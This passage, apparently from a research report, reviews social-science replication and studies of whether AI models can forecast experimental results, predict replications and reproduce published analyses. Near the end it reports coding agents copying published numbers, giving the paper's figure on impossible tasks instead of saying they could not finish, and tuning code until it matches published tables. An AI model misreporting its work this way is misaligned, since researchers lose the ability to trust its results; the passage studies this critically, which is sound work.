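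Some decline was inevitable, because the team replicated only positive results, which tend to be exaggerated. The exaggeration also made the replications less likely to detect real effects than their median power of 99.6% suggests, because that figure assumes effects as large as the original ones. With the median replication sample of 545, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 is only about 65%.

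### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues also scored the replications by twelve other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A made-up example using their median figures shows why the criterion matters. Suppose an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and from 0.02 to 0.18 for the replication. The replication succeeds if its interval only has to lie above zero, but fails if its correlation has to fall within the original's interval.

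| A replication succeeds if... | Papers that succeeded | The example |
|---|---|---|
| the two studies combined show a significant effect | 74.8% | succeeds |
| it does not rule out effects that the original study had at least a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% | succeeds |
| it is significant in the original direction | 49.3% | succeeds |
| its estimate lies within the original's confidence interval | 38.6% | fails |
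| the original estimate lies within its confidence interval | 28.6% | fails |

Combining the studies is a lenient test, because every original result was positive. The last criterion is strict, because it treats the original estimate as exact and large replications have narrow intervals. It also counts a replication as a failure if it finds a much stronger effect than the original.

The disagreement is mostly about what the claim was. In the example, there is probably some effect, and the original study probably overstated it. Judging the claim by whether an effect exists therefore gives a different verdict from judging it by the effect's size. Anyone who uses replications as ground truth for a language model also has to choose between these criteria, and that choice could change the model's apparent accuracy even if its predictions stay the same.

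### What a failed replication proves

A replication can miss a real effect by chance. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, 95 results were significant, 50 of them true. If scientists repeat those 95 studies at the same size, 25 of the true findings will fail to replicate, along with about 44 of the false ones. A finding that fails is still 36% likely to be true, down from 53%. If the replications are large enough to have 90% power, a failure lowers the probability to 10%.

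A successful replication is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because a false finding has only a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction again. Even a same-sized replication, if it succeeds, raises the probability that the finding is true from 53% to 96%. Vu and Faridani find the same asymmetry in real data. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, one success lowers the probability that the true effect is close to zero from 16% to 2%, a much bigger change than a failure makes. For social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, they put that probability at 76% before any replication, 82% after a failure and 21% after a success.

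These calculations assume that both studies test the same claim, and whether they do depends partly on theory. Tyner and colleagues consider a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its example of a president. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. If the result changes, the original claim may be false, or it may be true only of a popular president in his first year.

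A successful replication doesn't prove that the researchers interpreted their result correctly. If a questionnaire meant to measure happiness actually measures politeness, it can give the same misleading result every time. Replication only catches errors that vary from one study to the next. Language models have similar trouble detecting a falsehood that follows one consistent rule throughout their training text.

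### Passing one test says little about the others

A paper's result on a cheap test seems to be a poor guide to its result on an expensive one. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared the results of SCORE's three tests and found pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Education had the highest replication rate of any field (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%). Economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). Small samples make all of these figures uncertain.

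The correlations are weak partly because the tests detect different faults. An economist's flawless code can reproduce a result that was a fluke, and a real effect can't be reproduced if the psychologist who found it has lost the data. Noise also weakens the correlations, since each test's result for a given paper is uncertain. Aczel's team had removed papers that failed reproduction, so the correlation between reproduction and robustness is probably wrong.

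The weak correlations are a problem for the idea of a single credit score. A model could learn to recognise papers with reproducible results without learning which findings replicate, and calling a paper "reliable" means little without specifying which test it should pass.

### How well people foresee replication

Replications are slow and expensive, so SCORE also asked people to predict how they would turn out. One project, repliCATS, used structured groups whose members first judge a paper alone, then discuss and revise their judgements, according to its *Resources for participants*. The other, Replication Markets, combined surveys with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance that the finding will replicate.

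*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The best version of the markets predicted 76% of outcomes correctly and the best version of the groups 78%, a difference of one claim. The median versions scored 73% and 68%, respectively. The best figures probably overstate accuracy a little, particularly for the groups, because the *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains 38 methods of combining members' judgements, and some method will score well by luck. Given one finding that replicated and one that did not, the median version of each project's forecasts scored the replicated finding higher 76% of the time.

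Forecasters tend to overestimate how many findings will replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran prediction markets on whether well-known studies in social psychology and decision making would replicate. The markets implied that 70% would, and 57% did. They predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, only two more than someone would get by predicting that every study would replicate. Chandrashekar and colleagues also report pooled data from earlier projects, in which markets overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points and predicted 73% of outcomes correctly.

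In the same pooled data, findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, and other significant findings 28% of the time. Someone who looked only at the p-values and predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets.

Vu and Faridani turned this observation into a forecasting method in August 2026. They first use the published results in a field to estimate how large its true effects tend to be, correcting for selective publication. For a finding with a given p-value, they work out which true effects could have produced it and how likely each one is. The forecast is the average chance of a successful replication across those possible effects, weighted by how likely each effect is.

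The example of 1,000 hypotheses can show the calculation, because it has only two possible effects: none, or one that gives 50% power. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 comes from a true hypothesis with a probability of 27%, well below the 53% average for all significant results. The chance that it replicates at the same size is

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.73 × 0.025 = 0.15

For a p-value of 0.001, the probability that the hypothesis is true is 84%, and the chance of replication rises to 42%. The chance of replication can't exceed 50%, however small the p-value, because even true findings replicate only half the time in this example.

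Vu and Faridani tested their method on 70 studies that also had market forecasts, using the sample sizes the replicators actually chose. The method's Brier score was 0.216, compared with 0.220 for the markets. They say the method outperformed the markets, but it would be fairer to call this a tie. The method did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better in social science (0.190 against 0.217), and the two were level in psychology. The method was also well calibrated, while the markets were again too optimistic.

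It is still remarkable that the traders did only as well as a formula that used nothing but the strength of the statistical result, since they could read the papers, knew the field and could draw on the researchers' reputations. Either that number contains most of the useful information, or experts do not know how to use the additional information they have. An automated forecaster that reads the whole paper should at least beat the formula.

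### Does science correct itself?

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton named organised scepticism as one of the norms of science. This norm requires scientists to examine every claim by evidence and logic, whoever made it, and to submit their own claims to the same treatment. On this view, individual scientists may be biased or careless, but the community will find their mistakes.

Clair Patterson's work on the age of the Earth is one case that supports Merton's view. In 1953 Patterson used a new technique to show that the planet is 4.5 billion years old, 1.2 billion years older than earlier estimates. The New York Times quotes him recalling that some of the world's ablest critics were "trying to destroy my number", but his estimate is still accepted.

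Critics doubt that this is typical. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific methods, argued in 2012 that science does not necessarily correct itself, because scientists gain more from making new discoveries than from checking old ones, and errors can persist until someone checks. In 1976 archaeologists discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which they dated to about 14,500 years ago, far earlier than other known traces of people in the Americas. The New York Times reports that almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work. In March 2026 that team concluded that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute this conclusion. When the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell failed to reproduce another team's results, a journal rejected the report because it wasn't novel.

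Individual stories can't settle the argument, because people remember the errors that someone corrected and can't list the ones that nobody has found. SCORE is better evidence because it sampled papers without regard to fame, although practical limits decided which ones the teams could replicate. About half of the findings failed a replication test that, in most cases, someone could have run years earlier. The data were unavailable for three-quarters of the papers in the reproduction study, so an outside sceptic could not have checked the arithmetic. Merton's norm seems to describe what happens to prominent claims better than what happens to ordinary ones.

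More journals now require authors to share data and code. The US National Institutes of Health plans to pay for replications of important ideas and to start a journal for publishing those replications. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, told The New York Times that universities will not start rewarding people who do replications just because there are more places to publish them.

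### What reading cannot supply

Even scientists take most of what they know on trust. Brian Nosek, executive director of the Center for Open Science, says in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science* (Brown, 2026) that he relies on other people's reports even in his own area of research. A language model that judges a paper from its text also relies on what others report. It can notice a p-value close to 0.05, a small sample or a conclusion that goes beyond the results, and these clues have predictive value.

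Reading can't produce new observations. The original power-posing study had 42 participants, and researchers had to run another experiment, in Zurich, to see what happened with 200 more. Reading also can't uncover a mistake in a dataset that researchers never shared, though a model that has the data can look for one.

Rivals have a reason to look for faults in a finding. By Goldman's reasoning about experts, the failure of Patterson's critics to refute his result is strong evidence for it, because they would have been delighted to succeed. A model can learn about that dispute from the historical record, but most papers have no such record. Without one, the model can't tell whether critics tried and failed to refute the finding, refuted it but could not get published, or never tried.

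## Predicting which scientific findings will hold up

Researchers may want a language model to estimate how likely a replication is to support a published claim, or to use the design of an experiment nobody has run yet to predict its result. Models have become good at predicting results from designs, at least in some areas of social science. There is much less evidence that any automated method can pick out the published claims that will fail to replicate.

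### Why one skill may not carry over to the other

Suppose researchers plan to test twenty messages that encourage people to get vaccinated. A model could predict from general knowledge that most of them will change little, that a reminder with an appointment time will beat a slogan, and that insulting the reader will backfire. Now suppose a journal publishes only the messages that had a significant effect in the expected direction. Predicting the failures no longer helps, because the journal left out the insult and the messages that showed no effect. The model has to tell real effects from lucky ones among results that all look like successes.

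Selection of this kind lowers a model's measured accuracy even if the model is as good as before. Let r be the correlation between predictions and results across all the experiments, and let u be the spread of the published results as a share of the original spread. Among the published experiments, the correlation is roughly

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.85 and publication leaves 30% of the spread, the correlation falls to 0.44.

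A published paper contains useful information that a study design lacks, such as the p-value. But its authors knew the result when they wrote the introduction, and a good writer can make a fluke look like what the theory predicts. A model that judges a claim by how well the argument fits the data may therefore rate the claim as more reliable just because the paper is well written.

### SCORE's three automated systems

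The SCORE research programme, whose best human forecasts were right about 76% to 78% of the time, also produced three automated systems: Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods behind them. In a synthetic prediction market, computer programs trade contracts on whether a claim will replicate. Feature-based models add up measurable properties of a paper in a way a person can inspect. Other methods search a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) or break a paper's text into its claims and the arguments for them.

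The systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science says this calls for some caution about earlier reports that machines could make this distinction.

A likely reason is that the developers designed the systems to predict experts' judgements, because SCORE had a great many of these but few replication results. The systems matched the overall distribution of the judgements modestly well, but a system can do that without any information about individual claims. If experts give half the claims 0.7 and the other half 0.4, a system that assigns the same set of scores at random matches their distribution perfectly.

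Even a system whose scores moderately matched the experts' on individual claims would predict the outcomes less accurately than the experts do. Suppose the experts' scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes, and the system's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts'. If the system has no other information about the outcomes, its scores have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with them. A study of a few dozen replications would often fail to detect a correlation that small.

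### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science (COS) ran a public contest that gave teams replication outcomes to learn from, so they did not have to imitate experts. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round. For each claim, teams received details of the article, the text of the result and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006). Teams estimated the probability that each claim would replicate, and could enter up to three sets of forecasts. COS compared the teams by their best set, which slightly overstates their accuracy.

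| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Top fifth by confidence that replicated | Bottom fifth that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

In the first round, every team beat random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected Brier score of 0.33, but none beat a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. The replication rate was close to 50% whatever probability the teams gave, so their forecasts contained almost no information.

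COS then gave teams the first-round outcomes to train on. This probably helped a lot, because the second-round claims came from the same programme. Earlier replication projects had focused mostly on psychology and economics, while SCORE also covers fields such as education and political science. But seven of the 15 teams were new, so better methods may account for some of the improvement.

The second-round forecasts were still cautious. According to the Center for Open Science, they centred on a probability of replication of about 0.5 for the claims that failed and close to 0.6 for those that replicated. Most forecasts for the two groups overlapped.

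The claims in the third round came from a project on health behaviour. COS suspects that poorer calibration worsened the scores more than poorer discrimination did, but a rough calculation suggests the two effects were similar in size. In the second round, the top and bottom fifths alone contributed (0.23² + 0.22²)/5 = 0.020 to resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures discrimination. In the third they contributed (0.15² + 0.17²)/5 = 0.010, so poorer discrimination worsened the score by about 0.010. If teams had anchored on the second round's replication rate, so that every forecast was nine points too high, that would have worsened the score by 0.09² = 0.008. COS may still be right, because the most confident forecasts were more than nine points too high. With 41 claims, though, each fifth contains only about eight, so two different results would change its replication rate by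 25 points.

The contest's results so far do not show how well language models in particular predict which findings will hold up. Teams could use language models, AI agents or older kinds of machine learning, and COS did not link methods to scores in its reports on the three rounds. In August 2026, COS promised a fuller analysis for the autumn, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems.

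### What a useful forecast would score

Before the third round, COS said that automated methods would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a viable answer to the growing volume of research. If half the claims replicate, a perfectly calibrated method could reach 0.20 by splitting them into two equal groups with replication rates of 72% and 28%, a gap of 44 points. In the second round the teams managed a gap of 45 points, but only between the fifths of claims they were most and least confident in, which are easier to separate than the claims in the middle.

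Even a forecaster who knew the true size of every effect could not expect a Brier score of zero, because replication results depend partly on chance. A typical SCORE replication had about a 65% chance of detecting a typical effect, so this forecaster would predict 65% and expect a score of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23. Claims with no real effect are easier to predict, since their replications produce a significant result in the original direction only 2.5% of the time, giving an expected score of 0.02. The best possible average score therefore depends on how many of the claims describe small but real effects.

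*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) examined the thirteen criteria that SCORE used to decide whether a replication had succeeded. With studies of the usual size, none of the criteria could reliably determine this from one original study and one replication. Methods that pool the two studies and correct for bias in the original found an effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, whereas 55% of SCORE's claims replicated by the usual significance test. Some forecasters who lost points for trusting a claim may therefore have been right about the underlying effect.

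COS also compared the teams with baselines that were easy to beat, a constant and random numbers. Vu and Faridani's formula, which uses little besides p-values, scored 0.216 on a different set of studies. The teams had the p-values of many claims, so a team could beat 0.25 without learning anything from a claim's wording.

### Markets that mix people and programs

Letting people and programs trade in the same market is one way to combine human knowledge with computation. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes such markets, run in April 2023, before SCORE's results were public. Each program represented a past study with a known replication result, described by 41 features such as its statistics, its authors' records and the journal. None of the programs was a language model. A program whose study had replicated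 bought only "will replicate" contracts, and only for claims similar enough to its own study. In training, programs that made money produced slightly altered copies of themselves. Together, the programs' trades work much like a vote among the past studies most similar to a claim.

An automated dealer sold the contracts and changed the price after each trade. Under the rule it used, the price of a "will replicate" contract is

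price = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/b))

Here d is the number of "will replicate" contracts traders hold minus the number of "will not replicate" contracts they hold, and b sets how strongly each trade moves the price. If b is 100 and d is 50, the price is 0.62.

The programs learned from 402 replications. Then 97 researchers from six fields traded alongside them for 12 hours on 30 new claims, five from each field. In four of the six fields, the mixed markets did about as well as the programs alone, or better. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that combining people and programs is a plausible way to forecast replications.

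The published prices give little support for that. Chakravorti and colleagues scored the markets by mean absolute error, the average gap between the final price and the outcome, and this measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who gave all 30 claims a 100% chance would have had an error of 0.43, lower than the mixed markets' 0.45 and the programs' 0.47. The same prices also give Brier scores:

| Forecast for the 30 claims | Average for claims that replicated | Average for claims that failed | Correct predictions | Brier score |
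|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 0.67 | 0.66 | 17 | 0.249 |
| People and programs | 0.67 | 0.62 | 16 | 0.246 |
| The base rate (17 of 30) for every claim | 0.57 | 0.57 | 17 | 0.246 |

On their own, the programs hardly distinguished between claims. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished papers, note that the programs predicted success for all 30. The reviewers, who used language models themselves, also object that five claims per field are too few to rank the markets.

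For 15 of the claims, the researchers also ran markets with only human traders. People alone had a Brier score of 0.244, compared with 0.258 for the mixed markets and 0.262 for the programs. One of the 15 human prices looks like an error, because the paper lists it as 0.23 but records the market's prediction as "will replicate". If the price should have been 0.77, people alone scored 0.208. Because there were so few claims, that one correction would move the human traders from barely better than giving every claim a 50% chance to close to COS's target.

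### Predicting results before the experiment

Language models have done much better at predicting experiments. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this with a test called BrainBench. Each question paired the summary of a real neuroscience study with a copy altered to report different results, and the task was to pick the real one. Experts wrote 200 of the altered copies and GPT-4 wrote another 100. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that the models were 81.4% accurate, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists.

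BrainBench counts the result reported in the original paper as the right answer. If that result was a fluke, a model still got the point for predicting it, while a neuroscientist who doubted it did not. A high score shows that a model knows what neuroscientists tend to find and publish, which only partly overlaps with what is true.

GPT-4 matched human experts at forecasting the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) report a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the actual effects. The correlation was 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model. But this was a single study, and a forecaster who understood its main pattern could get many of the effects right at once.

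Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 experiments. All were preregistered surveys of nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. GPT-4 received a description of an imaginary respondent, then the text that real participants had read, and estimated how that respondent would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers to two versions of the text.

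These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, the correlation was 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. GPT-4 did less well on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Experts also did less well on these, and their pooled forecasts were about as accurate as the model's.

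Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be far off about their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. If a forecaster exactly doubles every effect, the correlation is 1, but each forecast misses by the full size of the effect, so the squared error is the same as for someone who predicts zero every time. A researcher who only wants to know which of five messages works best can ignore this bias, but it matters when deciding whether the best message is worth paying for. In that case, the researcher can halve the predictions once past results have revealed the bias.

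Bickley also points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. The model and the people must therefore have made somewhat different mistakes.

### Treatment effects in economics

Newer models can predict the size of an effect more accurately without simulating anyone. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave them the public plans for economics studies whose results first appeared in 2026. Nearly all were randomised experiments. A typical question was how much a pricing scheme would change the probability that a visitor bought something. The models, which could not search the web, gave an average forecast and a range for each question.

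Vivalt converted the effects and forecasts to standard deviations (SD) of the outcome to compare studies that used different units. The largest set of models was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers that came out in May 2026 or later. The second column of figures excludes the error from chance variation in the experiments, which Vivalt could calculate for 538 of the questions.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | With chance variation removed |
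|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Zero for every question | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted zero and 39% lower than if it had always predicted the average effect. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for predicting the average effect. These are worthwhile improvements over simple baselines, but the errors are small partly because the effects were small, so predicting zero every time would also have been close on many questions.

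Most of the models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models gave ranges that contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, while GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained it 65.3% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a reader could tell which forecasts to trust less. The exaggeration that affected GPT-4 had mostly gone. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast for one effect was 0.10 SD higher than for another, the real effect was on average 0.086 SD higher.

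Vivalt had no human forecasters answer the same questions, so the study can't show whether economists would have done better. The nearest comparison is with older research on development programmes, where the average effect in other studies of the same intervention predicted the effect in a new study with a median error of 0.093 SD. But that research covered different studies, whose effects may have been harder to predict.

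The questions are also a selected group. Claude Opus 5 wrote most of an initial list of 14,103 from the plans, with GPT-6 Astra as reviewer. Only 1,459 were kept, mainly because the papers often reported no number that clearly matched the question. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer, so the results may not extend to experiments with only a brief description. The hundreds of questions from 21 papers are not independent tests, because a model that misunderstands one experiment may get all its questions wrong. However, GPT-6 Astra's error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 when any single paper was left out.

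### Experiments on groups

Predicting how groups behave could be harder, since people in a group influence one another. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy decision-making experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. The first tested whether people take more risks when an epidemic response is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The second tested whether the number of deaths in a damaging military event affects whether people see hostile intent behind it. The third tested whether people like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary.

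GPT-4o simulated the participants, using profiles built from real respondents' survey answers. In some runs, the simulated people decided alone. In others, they discussed the question as equals, and the median answer became the group's decision. In the rest, they advised a leader, who made the choice. The simulated effects matched the human ones in both direction and statistical significance in all three individual experiments. For groups, the direction matched in five of six comparisons.

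That is weak evidence that the model can predict group behaviour, because coin tosses would match at least five of six directions 11% of the time. A more serious problem is that psychologists had described all three biases long before, and Kertzer and colleagues found that discussion did not significantly weaken them. A forecaster who expected each bias to appear in every setting could have done about as well as the simulation. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the method to choose which treatments to test on real groups.

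### Could the models have seen the results?

A model trained on a study's results can appear to predict them. This may have happened with the foreign-policy experiments, which were published two years before OpenAI released GPT-4o. It can't explain the results of the second round of COS's challenge, because the teams submitted their forecasts in January 2026, before SCORE published its outcomes in April.

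Ashokkumar and colleagues separately checked the studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, and the correlation remained high. In the earlier version of their study, it was 0.90 for unpublished studies, slightly higher than for the whole set. If GPT-4 had relied on remembered results, we would expect the correlation to be lower for these studies.

Vivalt used only papers whose results came out after a model's stated cutoff, then searched for earlier traces of those results, such as conference talks and abstracts on authors' websites. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none from the final set but some from papers Vivalt had already excluded, so asking them catches at least some leaks. Even after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had predicted best, every model still predicted results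 with less error than the average effect did.

The older models provide another check on whether leaked results explain the models' success. Claude Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, nine months before the first paper in the table, yet its error was close to that of GPT-6 Astra, whose data ran to the end of April 2026. GPT-5.1, with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, also beat both baselines. Leaked results are therefore unlikely to account for much of the models' success, although some of the experiments may have been discussed well before their results appeared.

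### From a forecast to a verdict on a published claim

Predicting a study's result from its design could still help readers judge published claims, if the model makes its forecast without seeing the result. Ashokkumar and colleagues examined one such use, choosing which effects to replicate. The reader treats the forecast as a second piece of evidence and combines it with the published estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

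Suppose a paper reports an effect of 0.40 SD with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a p-value of 0.008. A model that saw only the design predicted 0.05 SD. If its forecasts are as accurate as GPT-6 Astra's were in economics, their squared error averages 0.0145. The weights are one over each squared error:

combined estimate = (0.40/0.0225 + 0.05/0.0145) / (1/0.0225 + 1/0.0145) = 0.19

If the published effect is taken at face value, a replication of the same size has a 76% chance of success. Using the combined estimate and allowing for its remaining uncertainty, the chance is about 27%. If the model had predicted 0.40 SD, the estimate would not have changed and the chance would have been about 73%. The forecast can therefore distinguish between two claims with identical p-values, which Vu and Faridani's formula cannot do.

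The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on claims selected by journals as on a broad set of planned experiments. Selection should make it less accurate, because a surprising result is more likely to be published if it is a fluke or if the model has missed something real. Many of SCORE's claims also come from observational studies, while nearly all of Vivalt's come from randomised experiments. In addition, a model trained on an older paper can no longer forecast its result blind.

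## Reanalysing data, finding errors and ranking research

A model that has a paper's data can check the reported numbers by rerunning the analysis, and anyone can check the model's answer by comparing its result with the reported one. Mistakes that a model claims to find are harder to check, because someone who understands the study has to decide whether they are real. Judgements about which research is worth doing are the hardest to check, because experts disagree about them and the results may take years.

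### Running the authors' own code

The simplest form of reanalysis is to rerun a paper's shared code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave the data and code from 54 papers to two coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs. The agents had to complete 221 tasks, such as finding the value of a coefficient. The researchers removed titles and authors' names and blocked web search. They kept only results that were identical each of the three times they ran the code themselves, plus ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code were missing.

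Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The corresponding figures for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%. Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of tasks, often because the code needed a missing software package or pointed to a folder on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed every such problem. Alizadeh and colleagues chose papers whose code works, so these results measure the agents' skill rather than the state of the literature.

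Memory probably doesn't explain the results, since both agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended. But on CORE-Bench, an older test, both agents scored 100% on 28 social science papers when they could see the titles and authors' names, and only 88.9% and 76.5% when they could not.

### From a claim to a number

Many authors share data but no code, so a model has to write the analysis itself. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 do this for 180 studies from the SCORE programme. Take an invented study of 200 people, which found that reading a charity's annual report increases donations by 0.40 standard deviations. It would go through the pipeline like this:

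1. A trained annotator writes the claim as one plain sentence, "Reading the report increases donations", without naming variables or statistical methods.
2. Software converts the paper to text. The model receives the claim, the paper and the data, but not the authors' code.
3. The model inspects the data, decides which column measures donations, whom to leave out and what to adjust for, then writes and runs its own code.
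4. It submits a test statistic and a verdict, which can be that the data support the claim, show the opposite or are inconclusive.

Suppose the model reports a t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of 2.5, with 198 degrees of freedom. The researchers convert this to a correlation and then to Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations:

r = t / √(t² + 198) = 0.175

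d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.36

An estimate of 0.36 is within 0.05 of the published 0.40, so it meets the strict standard for recovering the effect. But the model analyses each study five times from scratch, and the researchers average the results. If four runs give 0.36 and the fifth leaves out the wrong people and gives 0.21, the average is 0.33 and the study counts as a miss. The verdict could still be "support", because it is decided by majority.

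For 84 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with the human analysts Aczel's team had recruited for its robustness tests. The model gave usable estimates for 82 of these studies and for 169 of all 180.

| Agreement with the original paper | Model, 169 studies | Model, 82 studies | Human analysts, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 | 24% | 40% | 28% |
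| Effect within 0.20 | 50% | 65% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 reached the original conclusion about as often as Claude on the full set, and recovered the effect to within 0.05 somewhat more often (34% and 31%).

The figures for the full set are lower partly because the original data were missing for some studies, so the model used data from a replication instead. If the model's result for one of these studies doesn't match the original finding, the reason may be that the finding did not replicate with new participants, rather than that the model made an error.

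The model's score of 95% doesn't show that it did better than the analysts, who scored 83%. All the claims came from papers that reported support for them, so a program that always printed "support" would have scored 100%. Closeness to the published effect is also a doubtful measure of quality. Aczel's analysts, who chose their own methods, tended to find smaller effects than the original papers did. If the original effects are inflated, estimates closer to them are less accurate. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the analysts' estimates. Holtdirk and colleagues also decline to call either the model or the analysts superior.

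The model did almost as well with less of the paper. It recovered 24% of effects to within 0.05 with the full text, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. This is some evidence that it wasn't copying numbers from the results section, and it also suggests that the model wasn't following the paper's method very closely. The model seems to have picked a natural way to test the claim with the columns available, which makes the exercise more like a robustness test than a reproduction.

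In nine runs, the model calculated a rank-sum statistic of 15 but reported it as a z-score, which produced an obviously wrong Cohen's d of about 40,000. The researchers reviewed every value above 10 by hand and discarded these nine results. That review would have missed a similar error that produced a Cohen's d of 0.3.

### When a match means copying

A model that can see the published answer may repeat it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) report in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* that agents often copied results directly in early versions of their system. The researchers therefore had one model describe the methods without the results, and blanked out every number in the tables. A second model received the description, the blanked-out tables and the data, and had to fill in the missing numbers. An automatic audit checked for forbidden files and for numbers that the code had not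 calculated.

The test used 48 papers in economics and political science that the Institute for Replication had already classed as fully reproducible. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in software called OpenCode, got the sign of a coefficient right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients fell within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values, the usual margin for a 95% confidence interval. The same model got only 75% of signs right in different software, so accuracy depends partly on the software.

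The agents were less consistent than those figures suggest. When Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat 20 of the papers, 25% to 32% of coefficients differed by more than 1.96 original standard errors between runs, so a single run that disagrees with a paper is weak evidence against it.

Copying is clearest in the ten impossible tasks in Alizadeh's test. Without the paper, both agents always said correctly that they could not complete them. With the paper, Claude Code did so only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%, and the agents tended to give the published number instead. When the prompt also asked for "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and the results closest to the paper's, Claude Code answered correctly 70.0% of the time and Codex 60.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute both agents' declines to this wording, but Claude Code did slightly worse when it had the paper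 without the added wording, so only Codex's further drop suggests that the wording was responsible.

An agent can also reach the published number by trial and error. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that writes code, compares the output with the published table, and revises the code until a model scores the match at 95 out of 100 or it runs out of attempts. This can help uncover an unreported choice, such as how the authors handled missing answers. But suppose the authors' code gives an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, while the paper reports 0.18 and 0.03. An agent that keeps changing the sample and the control variables may find some combination that gives 0.18. The match would show that such a combination exists, but not that the paper's analysis is right.

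### Testing a claim on new data

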